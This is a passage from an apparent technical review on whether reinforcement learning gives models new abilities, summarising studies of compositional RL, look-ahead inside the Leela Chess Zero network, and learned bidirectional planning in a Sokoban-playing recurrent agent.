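*Select and Improve* (2026) ran RL on chains of three to five algebra problems. RL taught the model to handle these chains if the earlier fine-tuning had included some chains of two. If it had included none, the model never succeeded at combining steps and RL brought no improvement, although the model could do every step separately. The paper acknowledges that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. One possible reason for the difference is that Yuan and colleagues used general language models,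 whose pretraining data may have included nested functions in computer code.

*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) found much the same with string functions nested four deep. With RL alone, the model never scored above 3%. After a short period of supervised training on combined examples, it scored 40%, and RL then raised that to about 50%. On an easier set of functions, it scored 48% after the supervised training and 61% after RL.

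In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied which combinations models learn. They used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 2, 5 and 7 make 24 as (5 + 7) × 2. After RL, models could handle more numbers than they had trained on, and found solutions with structures absent from training. They learned balanced structures, in which two small calculations feed into a final one, before long one-sided chains. Difficulty depended on shape as well as depth. Among structures of the same depth, the models remained unreliable on those with most of the calculation in the right-hand part of the expression.

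### Experiments with known pretraining data

With a general language model, nobody can be sure whether a skill that appears after RL was already in the pretraining text. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem by pretraining a small transformer only on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols. They then trained it with RL, rewarding correct final answers. After RL, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts.

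The researchers also fine-tuned the model on its own correct answers. This worked well at first but then stopped helping, because the model produced many invalid shortcuts. With RL, the model instead concentrated on valid steps that it could reuse. The result favours the view that RL can create new strategies, though here they emerged only if pretraining had organised the simple rules into procedures, which RL could then shorten.

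*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used artificial reasoning tasks to test when RL does and doesn't extend a model's abilities. RL raised pass@128 only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the training tasks were difficult for the model but not out of reach. RL can only make a model more reliable on types of problems it has already mastered, and it has no successes to reinforce on those the model never solves.

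### What the two sides agree on

Both sides agree that RL makes a model much more likely to solve a problem on its first attempt. Both also report that standard RL on mathematics problems adds little to the set of problems the base model can solve in a few hundred attempts, and may shrink that set. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods, and suggest that larger-scale training or interaction with an environment over many steps might do better. Researchers who report new abilities mostly found them in models that either had the component skills already and were training on tasks at the edge of their competence, or had received a few demonstrations.

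Some of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. Suppose a chess puzzle requires three moves, and a model gives each correct move a probability of 2%. Its chance of playing all three is 8 in a million, so it has only a 0.2% chance of solving the puzzle at least once in 256 attempts. If RL raises each probability to 80%, the model solves the puzzle in about half of its attempts. By the pass@256 test, it has gained an ability. But the model would already sometimes play each correct move, so RL can equally be described as only changing the probabilities. Under either description, the change is useful for planning, which depends on finding the whole sequence.

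Shen and colleagues point out that developers should put more of their computation into pretraining if RL mostly sharpens existing abilities, and more into RL if it can discover new ones. Their results partly support both views, since RL gave the larger gains in pass@1, while pass@16 depended more on pretraining.

### RL from random weights

None of these studies trained a language model by RL from random weights. They varied the amount of pretraining or the kind of data used before RL, so they can't show what a language model would learn from reward alone. Extending Shen and colleagues' formula to zero pretraining wouldn't show this either, because the formula describes models that already solve some puzzles.

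*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) comes closest, although its agent uses no language. In pretraining, a transformer learned to move around a grid by imitating an agent that wanders between the upper-left and lower-right corners, switching destinations at random. The transformer could also output "A" or "B", special actions that served as thoughts. The researchers then set a harder task with a sparse reward, and expected these thoughts to help the transformer use the skills it had learned in pretraining.

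The researchers compared pretrained transformers with ones that started from random weights, each with and without the special "thinking" actions, and ran every version five times. The transformers with random starting weights learned nothing in either case. Pretraining helped even without the special actions, which surprised the researchers.

This is direct evidence that a transformer trained from random weights can fail on a task where pretraining helps. But it failed because the reward was sparse, and there are ways to deal with that other than pretraining. In Yang and colleagues' proof, described earlier, a small transformer learned to search a tree from reward alone because it began with easy trees. A fair test for language models would train a randomly initialized model on similar tasks that get gradually harder, and compare it with a pretrained model that had the same total computation.

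## Look-ahead inside a chess network

The experiments on pretraining measured how well models performed after RL, but they couldn't show what the models compute. Researchers have studied in detail what the network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero computes.

Jenner and colleagues studied a version of Leela with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, about the size of the small GPT-2 language model. Like language models, it is a transformer, but it has a slot for each of the 64 squares of the board instead of one for each token. Each square has a list of 768 numbers, which every layer updates. The 24 attention heads in each layer copy information between squares. After the last layer, the network scores each move using only the numbers at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that an architecture of this kind raised Leela's playing strength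 by more than 100 Elo points.

This layout requires information about the immediate move to end up on that move's squares, which suggested that information about a later move might be on the later move's squares.

Leela's tree search looks ahead by design, so Jenner and colleagues removed it and gave the network a single forward pass for each position. (They also fine-tuned the network to do without the seven previous positions it normally receives, because they planned to alter positions and could not easily invent matching histories.)

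### Choosing the puzzles

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning first move and a best line of at least three moves, counting both sides. They kept only those that met three conditions. First, a tiny version of Leela, with 390,000 parameters, had to give each of the player's moves a probability of at most 10%, which removed puzzles that rules of thumb can solve. Second, the full network had to give each of those moves at least 50%. If it got a puzzle wrong, it might still have looked ahead along another line, but the researchers would not have known which one to look for. Third, the opponent's reply had to be fairly obvious, because otherwise the researchers could not have predicted the third move.

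About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set. The results therefore concern hard positions that Leela plays correctly, and they don't show what it does in ordinary positions. The filters also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply captures the piece that has just moved, compared with 47% before filtering. Most of the effects described below are weaker in the other 17%.

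A puzzle that the tiny network fails to solve doesn't necessarily require look-ahead. The full network is about 280 times larger, so it could store many more rules of thumb.

### Patching one square at a time

The puzzle from the first section (knight to g6, pawn takes knight, rook to h4 with checkmate) passes these filters.

Jenner and colleagues used activation patching to find where the network stores the information it needs. They ran the network on the original position and on a slightly altered one in which knight to g6 was no longer a good move. They then copied the numbers for one square at one layer from the altered run into the original run, and let the original run finish. If the probability of knight to g6 fell, that square held information the network needed at that layer.

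An obvious change, such as a new pawn that attacks g6, would disrupt both rules of thumb and look-ahead. A program therefore tried a few hundred small changes to each position, such as adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. It kept changes that reduced Leela's probability for the right move to below 10% but had little effect on the tiny network. In the g6 puzzle, the change was on h6.

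In the early layers, patching h6 had the largest effect because the two inputs differed only there. In the last layers, g6 mattered most because the network reads the score of a move to g6 from that square. In the middle layers, the most important square was h4, where the rook would give checkmate two moves later.

The same pattern held across the dataset. The researchers measured effects in log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the right move. Patching the third move's target square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, they considered the 61 squares in each puzzle that were neither altered nor the target of the player's first or third move. Patching the most damaging of these lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

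The opponent's reply had no comparable effect, even in puzzles where it landed on a different square from the other moves. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious to matter, or that suppressing it doesn't make the first move worse. Cruz later trained probes that could read the reply from the activations with high accuracy. The network therefore represents the reply, but how it uses that information is less clear.

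### From the later move back to the first

If h4 holds information about the rook's mate, that information has to reach g6 before it can affect the choice of the knight move. Jenner and colleagues patched the attention heads one at a time and found that one, L12H12, mattered far more than the rest. In each pass, a head computes 4,096 attention entries, one for each ordered pair of the 64 squares, which set how much information flows from one square to the other. In 29.8% of the puzzles, L12H12's largest entry was the one from the third move's target square to the first move's.

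They then set only that entry to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the right move fell by more than 1.5, which would take a probability of 50% to about 18% or lower. Setting the other 4,095 entries to zero at once had a much smaller effect. The network has about 1.5 million attention entries, yet removing one of them can change the chosen move. But in puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares, removing the other 4,095 entries together had the larger effect. This head may therefore be specialised for lines in which the opponent captures the piece that has just moved.

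Other heads connect squares according to how a piece moves. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 that mostly connect squares a knight's move apart, 27 that do the same for bishops and 29 for rooks. They suspected that the network uses these heads to work out what a piece would do after a future move. To test this, they blocked the information leaving the third move's target square in the heads for the piece that makes that move. In the g6 puzzle, this would mean blocking h4 in the rook heads, so the network couldn't use them to work out that a rook on h4 gives checkmate. They tested puzzles with lines longer than three moves, and in 60% of them the log odds of the right move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

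### Reading the third move with a probe

The patching results show that the third move's target square matters, but not that it encodes the move itself. Jenner and colleagues therefore trained a probe to find that square among the 64. For each candidate square y, the probe computes

score(y) = h_yᵀ M h₁

where h_y is the list of numbers at y, h₁ is the list at the first move's target square, and M is a matrix that the probe learns. The form copies the way an attention head compares two squares. The probe found the right square in 92% of puzzles it had not trained on, using activations from layer 12. The same kind of probe trained on a copy of Leela with random weights reached 15%, so most of the accuracy comes from what Leela has learned and not from the probe.

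Together, the probe and the patching provide much of the evidence needed to meet the three conditions for planning. The probe shows that the network represents a later move, the piece-movement heads suggest that it works out the consequences, and the patching shows that this affects its choice. The evidence that the network evaluates consequences is the weakest of the three, because the same heads probably have many simpler uses.

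### Longer lines and competing lines

Cruz repeated these tests on longer puzzles. He sorted them by which moves land on the same square, because the network handles these types differently. In his notation, the g6 puzzle is a 112 because its first two moves land on one square and its third on another. In a 11223, the first two moves land on one square, the next two on a second, and the fifth on a third, so the second and fourth moves are captures.

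Cruz found that the fifth move's target square influenced the first move in most types of puzzle. The effect was strong in 11223 puzzles and barely visible in 11233 ones. For the seventh move, patching had a small effect, and the probe did only slightly better than on a random network. He considers seven moves, four by the player and three by the opponent, close to the limit of the network's look-ahead.

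L12H12 also carries information from the fifth move back to the first. It responds to the same pattern of squares whether the pattern occurs in moves one to three, three to five or five to seven. This is evidence that the network hasn't simply memorised separate templates for two-move and three-move combinations. But the mechanism isn't completely general. L12H12 is most active when the line ends in checkmate, a different head is more active when it doesn't, and in some types of puzzle no single head stands out.

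Cruz also tested whether the network looks ahead along more than one line of play. He selected puzzles in which it assigned at least 30% probability to each of two first moves, with a clear continuation for both and no checkmate. The later moves also had to land on different squares. Roughly 600 of about four million Lichess puzzles qualified. When he patched the square of the third move in one line, the probability of the first move in the other line often rose.

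This means the network looks ahead along both lines in the same pass. It is weaker evidence that the network compares them, because the probabilities of all moves must sum to 1, so lowering one move's score makes the others more probable even if the network computed each score separately. L12H12 did seem to work on each line independently. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found something similar in a newer Leela network. They broke its computation into simpler features, traced which of them affected each candidate move, and found that the pathways for different moves ran largely in parallel. If the network compares lines only when it turns scores into probabilities, this is search in the minimal sense of comparing several lines. A hand-written search can also use what it finds in one line to decide which line to examine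 next.

Cruz concedes that he can't tell whether the network is planning or using sophisticated pattern matching. He suggests testing it on positions unlike those in the training data, or on chess with slightly different rules.

### Forgotten puzzles

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, which Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek first posted in 2025 and have since revised, shows that a network containing a look-ahead mechanism doesn't always play the move that the mechanism finds.

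The researchers used the logit lens, which shows what move the network would choose if it stopped early. They switched off all the layers after a given one (the layers are numbered from 0 to 14) and passed the unfinished result to the policy output. In one of their examples, which resembles the g6 puzzle with colours reversed, Black's knight goes to g3 with check, a pawn takes it, and Black's rook gives checkmate from h6.

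| Stopping point | Most probable move | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | Queen to f2 | 24% |
| Layer 3 | Queen takes d2 | 26% |
| Layer 6 | Knight to g3 (correct) | 27% |
| Layer 9 | Queen to g1, check | 49% |
| Layer 12 | Rook to h6 | 52% |
| Layer 13 | Knight to g3 (correct) | 49% |
| Final output | Knight to g3 (correct) | 88% |

The most probable move changes several times, from a capture to a check and then to the rook move that should come second in the line, but the network's final output is correct. In many other puzzles, the right move is the most probable at some middle or late layer, but another move replaces it in the final output. Using filters much like those of Jenner and colleagues, the researchers found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved.

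About 87% of the forgotten solutions involve a sacrifice and 77% begin with a check, but in 68% of cases the network finally chooses a quiet move.

The researchers repeated the three tests on these puzzles and found that the network still looked ahead. The third move's target square again had an outsized effect, L12H12 again carried information back to the first move, and a probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

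Even so, the network may not have found every forgotten solution by look-ahead. The middle layers favour aggressive moves in general, so a sacrifice can rank first there without any calculation. To check, the researchers took forgotten puzzles that showed signs of look-ahead and in which the right move still ranked first at layer 13. When they cut the key entry in L12H12, the right move lost first place in 30% of cases, compared with 10% when they cut all the other entries in that head instead. Cutting the matching entry in a second head as well raised the figure from 30% to 44%. The researchers treat these figures as lower bounds, because the information can take other routes.

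### What overrides the solution

To find out what replaces the correct moves, Sandmann and colleagues used scoring terms from an old version of Stockfish to measure how the moves favoured at each layer affect qualities such as king safety and threats. The early and middle layers favour attack, while the late layers increasingly favour safety. In 63% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention step and lost its place only in the feed-forward step that follows.

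To make the network give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats, they then added a fixed vector to its activations at layer 13. With this change, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Random vectors had far less effect, so the weight the network normally gives to reducing threats is a cause of these errors.

The steering result doesn't prove that the network had already worked out those solutions. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering also led the network to solve 34% of those it had not solved at any layer. Overall, it solved 519 more puzzles with steering but failed 129 that it had solved before. Steering seems to make the network play more boldly in general, which helps in puzzles because many of them require a sacrifice.

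In forgotten puzzles, the network's value output gives the player an average winning chance of 22% before the right move and 76% after it. So although the network represents the winning line well enough for a probe to read it, its evaluation of the starting position mostly doesn't reflect the win.

The late layers also improve the network's play overall. In a tournament between versions of the network that stopped at different layers, the version that stopped at layer 13 had a rating of 1670 and the full network had 2268. The last layer therefore adds about 600 points, although it often removes the right move in forgotten puzzles. Caution usually leads to better moves in chess, but puzzles are exceptions.

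Lin and colleagues describe a similar error in the newer network. White can checkmate at once by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, but the network gives this move 29% and a pawn capture 36%. They trace the error to features that overrate White's need to defend a pawn on g2. They studied a single position, but the result suggests that the problem persists in newer networks.

### Learning look-ahead from a planner's output

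How Leela learned to look ahead matters for comparing training routes. As in AlphaZero, the policy is trained on positions from self-play games to predict the share of visits that a tree search gave to each possible move. It therefore learns to predict what a hand-written planner will recommend, and the result of the game affects it only through the search.

The target doesn't include the search's reasoning. In the g6 puzzle, it would give most of the weight to the knight move and would not include the rook's move to h4, which becomes a target only in a different position, after the pawn has captured the knight. Nobody trained the network to represent both moves at once. It presumably learned to do so because this helped it predict how the search would distribute its visits.

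Leela is therefore ambiguous evidence about RL from scratch. The system learned from self-play without human examples, and the network came to look ahead along the way. But the system already planned with a search program that people had written. The network only had to approximate that program's results in a single pass, so these experiments can't show whether reward alone would have led it to look ahead. An agent that learns without any search program, such as the Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues studied, is a better test.

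Leela is unusually good evidence that a network can learn to look ahead by predicting the output of something that plans. Its policy is trained with a cross-entropy loss, the same kind that trains a language model to predict the next token. People also plan, and their text contains the results, so pretraining on text might have a similar effect. The analogy is loose, because Leela's target rates every legal move and usually comes from a search that plays better than the network alone, whereas a text contains only what one writer chose to put down. Jenner and colleagues suggest that DeepMind's chess transformer, which learned from another planner, Stockfish, may also have learned to look ahead. Repeating the experiments on a network trained only on human games would be a closer test for language models.

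The forgotten puzzles show a weakness of learning in this way. These positions probably never occurred in training, and the network applied habits that work in ordinary games. The training search gives the right move 93% of its visits on average, so the target was good and would have corrected the network if the positions had occurred. Sandmann and colleagues point out that the RL used for reasoning models has no such correction, because it can reinforce only solutions that the model already samples.

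### The unknown algorithm

Nobody has described the whole procedure by which Leela looks ahead. Researchers know some of its parts, such as L12H12 and the piece-movement heads, but not what determines which future moves the network represents or how it evaluates a line. Lin and colleagues' method covers all the layers, not just selected heads, but they still describe the understanding of Leela's internal computation as incomplete.

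It is also unclear how often the network relies on look-ahead. Sandmann and colleagues found signs of it in 86% of the forgotten puzzles they could test. They counted a puzzle if patching the later moves' squares did more damage than 95% of patches to random squares. But they had selected these puzzles for being hard and having one forced line. A quiet position with several reasonable moves may have no best line for a probe to find, so the methods used on puzzles can't easily measure look-ahead in the positions that make up most of a game.

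## Planning inside a Sokoban agent

An agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban is a useful test of whether reward alone can produce planning because, unlike Leela's network, it trained without a search program or examples of good play.

### A game of irreversible pushes

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and has to push every box onto a target. Walking into a box pushes it one square ahead if that square is free. The player can't pull boxes, so some pushes can never be undone. In the made-up level below, walls surround the grid and blank squares are floor.

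| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | agent | | | | |
| **2** | | box | | wall | wall |
| **3** | | | wall | wall | wall |
| **4** | | | | | target |

The solution takes eight moves. The agent steps right to b1 and pushes the box down twice, to b4. It then walks through a3 to a4 and pushes the box right three times. If it starts by pushing the box right instead, the box lands on c2, closer to the target, but the level can no longer be solved because the walls on d2 and c3 keep the box from ever moving again.

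The levels in the studies below have a playable area of 8 by 8 squares with four boxes and four targets, so a box on a target can block another box's path. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the puzzle's size.

### An agent without a built-in planner

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the agent, a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). Its memory is laid out like the board, with each of its three layers holding a set of numbers for every square. Each layer updates a square's numbers from those of that square and the squares around it, using the same weights for every square. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move and keeps its memory from one move to the next. A final block turns the memory into a policy and a value.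 The version that later researchers studied has 1.29 million parameters, about 1/85 as many as the Leela network.

No part of this design predicts the board that will follow a move. The agent starts from random weights and learns by a policy-gradient method, which changes the weights in proportion to

(g − v) × gradient of log π(a)

where π(a) is the probability the policy gave to the chosen move a, v is the value the network predicted, and g is an estimate of the total reward that followed. A move that turns out better than predicted becomes more probable. The agent earns 10 for finishing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target, and it loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and a little for every move.

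The reward for each box lets an agent that starts out moving at random learn before it can finish a level. The variety of the levels also seems to help. Guez and colleagues trained some agents on 900,000 levels and others on 1,000. The agents with 1,000 levels did worse even on the levels they had trained on. The researchers believe that a large collection acts as a natural curriculum, in which easier levels prepare the agent for harder ones.

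### Signs of planning in the agent's behaviour

Guez and colleagues judged planning by the agent's performance, without examining its internal workings. After a billion training steps, the agent solved 99% of levels it had never seen. A ResNet, a deep network with no memory between moves, solved 96%, and three networks whose designs imitate planning procedures solved between 56% and 84%. The agent had trained only on levels with four boxes, but its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven.

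The agent also performed better when it had extra time to compute. The researchers held it still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, so its network kept computing while the board stayed the same, and its success on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network did not improve with the extra steps.

On the hardest levels, a larger version of the agent solved 80% in less than 48 minutes of evaluation. A hand-written tree search guided by a small DRC network solved 94%, but it took ten hours.

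Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy of the agent and looked at how it used the extra time. Six extra steps raised its success rate by 4.7%. In the levels that it solved only with these steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four moves too early when it didn't have them.

The agent sometimes walks in a circle and returns to where it started without touching a box. Several experiments suggest that this gives the network time to compute, although every move reduces its reward. Most of the circles begin within the first five moves, when a wrong push can do the most damage. Holding the agent still for six steps removed about 75% of these early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of stationary steps, the agent then followed the path it had originally taken after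 the circle for at least 30 moves in at least 60% of levels. They also retrained the agent with an option to stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, and it replaced many of its circles with waiting.

### Reading plans from the network

A network that relies on rules of thumb might also improve with extra passes, so these results don't show that the agent plans. Bush and colleagues therefore tested a DRC agent against their three conditions for planning. They trained it for 250 million moves and looked for two concepts that a Sokoban planner could use.

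One concept is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off a given square, or "never" if it won't. In the example level, the correct labels are "down" for b2 and b3, "right" for b4, c4 and d4, and "never" for every other square. The other is the side from which the agent will next step onto a square. That label is "left" for b1, which the agent enters from a1, and "up" for b2, which it enters from above. Both concepts describe the agent's future moves, so the researchers could determine the correct labels only by letting it finish the level.

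Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict these labels from the network's memory. The simplest probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer held for a given square. It did far better than a probe that used the same square of the board, so the network had already computed something about its future moves. Giving the probe the surrounding 3 by 3 block hardly helped, which means the network stores the plan for each square in its memory for that square.

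When the probes' predictions are drawn as arrows on the board, they usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. The researchers then held the agent still for five steps in each of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra passes per level. Over the 15 passes, the predicted routes came to match what the agent eventually did more closely. The agent also solves more levels when it has this extra time, which matters because a plan can match the agent's later moves without being a good plan.

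Taufeeque and colleagues found that the plan improves faster while the agent circles. They scored the predicted box directions with F1, a measure of accuracy that counts both false alarms and misses. At the start of a circle the score was 51%, compared with 68% at similar points in other levels, so the agent tends to circle when its plan is poor. The score then rose by 0.96 percentage points per step, compared with 0.60 elsewhere.

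#### Routes that change before the first push

The arrows also show the agent changing its plans. In several hand-made levels, the agent first plans to move a box down a short corridor, where it could not get behind the box to push it. A few passes later, it plans a longer route that works. In other levels, it first plans to move two boxes to the same target, then reassigns one of them to a different target.

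Bush and colleagues built one set of levels to test whether such changes depend on the length of the route. The agent starts beside a box, with a target just beyond it at the entrance to a corridor. Pushing the box onto that target earns an immediate reward but shuts the agent out of the corridor, where another box and target wait at the far end. With a corridor 2 squares long, the agent solved at least half of the levels without extra time. It needed two extra steps to solve that many when the corridor was 10 squares long, and three when it was 14. The arrows grew backwards from the far end, and when they reached the entrance, the planned first push changed.

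The network still draws routes in levels quite unlike those in training. It connects boxes to targets even when the agent isn't on the board. If a new wall blocks a planned route, the network draws a different one. But when the researchers removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan sometimes stayed on the old route. They conjecture that the network treats some routes as finished and stops revising them.

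These examples are the main evidence that the agent evaluates its plans, and the researchers describe them as qualitative. The researchers chose levels where the plans are easy to see, so the examples show what the network can do but not how often it does it.

### Redirecting the agent

Bush and colleagues tested whether the plans affect the agent's behaviour by changing them. Each probe has a learned vector for every label. Adding the vector for "never" to the memory at a square should make the network plan as if nothing will happen there, and adding the vector for "right" should make it plan a push to the right.

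The researchers used 200 levels with a short and a long route for walking to the boxes, and another 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. The researchers added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for a direction at the start of the long one, then counted how often the agent solved the level by the long route. As a baseline, they added random vectors of similar size.

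| Success in redirecting the agent | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, learned vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, learned vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The learned vectors worked better than random ones in every layer. Some random vectors also diverted the agent often, so part of the effect in the first two layers may come from disturbing the short route, regardless of what the vector represents. The result for boxes is clearest in the third layer, because random vectors almost never worked there.

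These levels were simple and specially made, but Taufeeque and colleagues ran a similar test on positions from hard levels, using a more precise method of changing the memory. Changing a box's planned direction changed its actual direction in 49% of cases. This rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without getting the box obviously stuck. Changing the agent's own planned direction worked in only 7% of cases, or 21% by the more generous count. The box routes therefore seem to be the core of the plan. Bush and colleagues likewise suspect that the network mainly plans routes for the boxes and then fits the agent's steps around them.

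#### Plans and thinking time emerge together

Bush and colleagues also saved a copy of the network every million moves for the first 50 million moves of training. For each copy, they measured how well probes could read the two concepts and how many more of 1,000 medium levels it solved when given five extra steps. The two measures rose together, and the agent reliably benefited from extra time only once its final layer represented the concepts well. Many abilities improve early in training, so this correlation alone would be weak evidence. Together with the interventions, it suggests that the agent uses the extra time to improve these plans.

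### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the procedure from the network's weights and found that they no longer needed probes. The network has 96 channels, 32 in each layer, and each channel holds one number for every square of the board. In many channels, a strong activation on a square means that a box, or the agent, will later leave that square in a particular direction. The researchers call these path channels.

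On the example level, a simplified version of the procedure would go as follows. The listed squares are those from which the network plans to push the box.

| Stage | Box-down map | Box-right map |
|---|---|---|
| Routes start at the box and the target | b2 | b2, d4 |
| Routes grow | b2, b3 | b2, c4, d4, with a negative value on c2 |
| Routes meet | b2, b3 | b4, c4, d4, with b2 fading |
| One route remains | b2, b3 | b4, c4, d4 |

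The network first marks possible pushes next to boxes and targets. The box on b2 could be pushed down or right, and a box could enter the target on e4 from d4.

Small sets of weights called plan extension kernels then lengthen these routes one square at a time. Some extend a route forward from a box, and others extend it backward from a target. In the example, the downward route grows from b2 to b3, while the route into the target grows back from d4 to c4 and b4. Other kernels link different directions, but they are weaker, so a route tends to turn only when it cannot continue straight. These kernels join the two routes at b4, where the box has to turn right.

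Walls and targets add negative values that stop a route from running through them. A negative value can also travel back along a route and erase it. Here the push right from b2 leads to c2, where every further push would hit a wall. The negative value on c2 therefore spreads back to b2 and weakens the push right. The downward route also runs into a wall, below b4, but there it connects with the route from the target, and that connection supports it.

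Finally, rival directions on the same square suppress each other, so only the strongest stays active. On b2, "down" suppresses "right". Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on a level with two equally good routes. One route started slightly stronger and suppressed the other within two steps. After the researchers deleted the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

The researchers used the same method to test how the network erases failed routes. In a level of 20 by 20 squares, the network planned a route backward from the target, reached a dead end, erased the route and tried another. When the researchers forced the negative values at the dead end to be positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall.

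The full network does all this for several boxes at once. Two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions at different times, so the network stores pushes more than about ten moves ahead in separate long-term channels. It moves a later push into the short-term channels once the earlier push is done.

#### What this procedure adds up to

The procedure is a bidirectional search, because routes grow from both ends until they meet. Bush and colleagues had already suggested this from the arrows they saw. Searching from both ends suits a network that can extend a route only one square per operation, since each half covers only part of the distance. The one-square limit also helps explain why longer corridors required more thinking time.

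An experiment with AI agents as researchers suggests that bidirectional search is harder to discover than the probe results. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of AI agents a trained Sokoban agent and Bush and colleagues' research question, but not their findings. The group recovered 75.8% of the findings on average and did best on those that came from probes, but it missed the bidirectional planning. The AI agents had no web access, although the original paper may have been in their models' training data.

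The kernels also contain part of a world model. They encode where a box ends up after a push in each direction, and their negative values encode which pushes are impossible. The network learned these rules from reward, without being trained to predict the next board.

At first, it was less clear whether the network searches, in the sense of comparing several sequences of moves. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a stored value for each plan, didn't find one, and concluded with low confidence that the network does not search by scoring whole plans. Their later work shows that the network does compare alternative routes, but square by square, through the strength of its activations. This is stronger evidence of comparison than there is for Leela, whose pathways for different moves seem to run mostly in parallel.

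A route's strength does not measure its reward. In one test, the researchers planted two unfinished routes in the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other seven, each two squares short of the target. The network finished both and chose the longer one, although it would take more moves. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter one. Normally the agent prefers short routes because they connect first. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that a network that judges routes by its own standard, separate from reward, is a mesa-optimizer.

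#### Evidence for the procedure

The researchers classed 59 of the 96 channels as path channels. To test this, they repeatedly erased what chosen channels had stored from earlier steps, so that the network had to recompute those channels from the current board. Erasing the path channels' stored values cut the share of medium levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers also tried 37 randomly chosen path channels, which still cut the share by 41.3%.

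Understanding the procedure also let Taufeeque and colleagues repair a failure. On a 40 by 40 board, planned routes fade before they connect, because the network's learned weights are strong enough only for 10 by 10 boards, counting the outer walls. They multiplied the weights that maintain the routes by a constant, and the agent solved a 40 by 40 level without further training. They give the constant as 1.4 in the main text but as 1.2 in the appendix, where 1.4 leaves the plan stuck in a loop. Even with this change, routes fade on much larger boards.

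Four more networks, trained from different random weights, also developed path channels and extension kernels, and most showed the same suppression between rival directions. In the main network, that suppression developed within the first 19 million of two billion training steps. Training this design with reward seems to produce much the same procedure each time.

The account doesn't yet explain how the agent decides to switch from one box to another in the middle of a plan. A small change, such as moving the agent by one square, can also make the network choose a different and sometimes worse plan, and the researchers don't know why.

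### Beyond one design and one game

The DRC agent shows that reward alone, starting from random weights, can produce a network that plans. But people chose a design that makes planning in Sokoban unusually easy. Its memory has a place for every square, and one small set of weights can represent a push anywhere on the board. Building routes from both ends also works well because a Sokoban board shows where the boxes are and where they have to go. Many tasks don't show their starting points and goals this clearly. A programmer fixing a bug, for example, may not know in advance what the repaired program will look like.

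Beyond this one network, Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a ResNet that plays Sokoban, and Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) also found that a ResNet's plan affects its moves. Planning therefore doesn't depend on a memory that lasts from one move to the next. But a ResNet of this kind still processes the board as a grid, so these results can't show whether an agent would learn to plan without that layout.

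Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a DRC agent that plays Mini PacMan, in which the player collects food in a maze while ghosts chase it. This suggests that the result isn't limited to Sokoban, but they call these probing results preliminary, and Mini PacMan is also played on a small grid. Neither check shows whether a generic agent would plan in a generic environment.

The learned procedure works only partly on larger boards. The agent's output block accepts only boards of the original size, so in 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with simple probes that read the next move from the agent's memory. The agent then solved 221 of 486 levels that fit within the original size, and 64 of 484 that were larger in both height and width. Part of that drop is probably because the larger levels are harder for any player. But the agent also failed on zigzag corridors, which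 are long but simple, once the board reached 16 by 16 squares, however long it had to think.

The world model is even narrower. Its weights encode how boxes move when pushed, and nothing in the network's training rewarded learning how they move when pulled. The same training method might well produce a planner for a game that allowed both, but learning the new rules would take more episodes of play.

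## How language models plan after reinforcement learning

Researchers could trace almost square by square how the Sokoban agent builds a route, because its network is small and its memory has the same layout as the board. Language models are hundreds or thousands of times larger, and they can plan in written text as well as in their activations. The evidence on how they plan is more scattered, and some of it concerns abilities they may have had before RL.

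### World models from predicting moves

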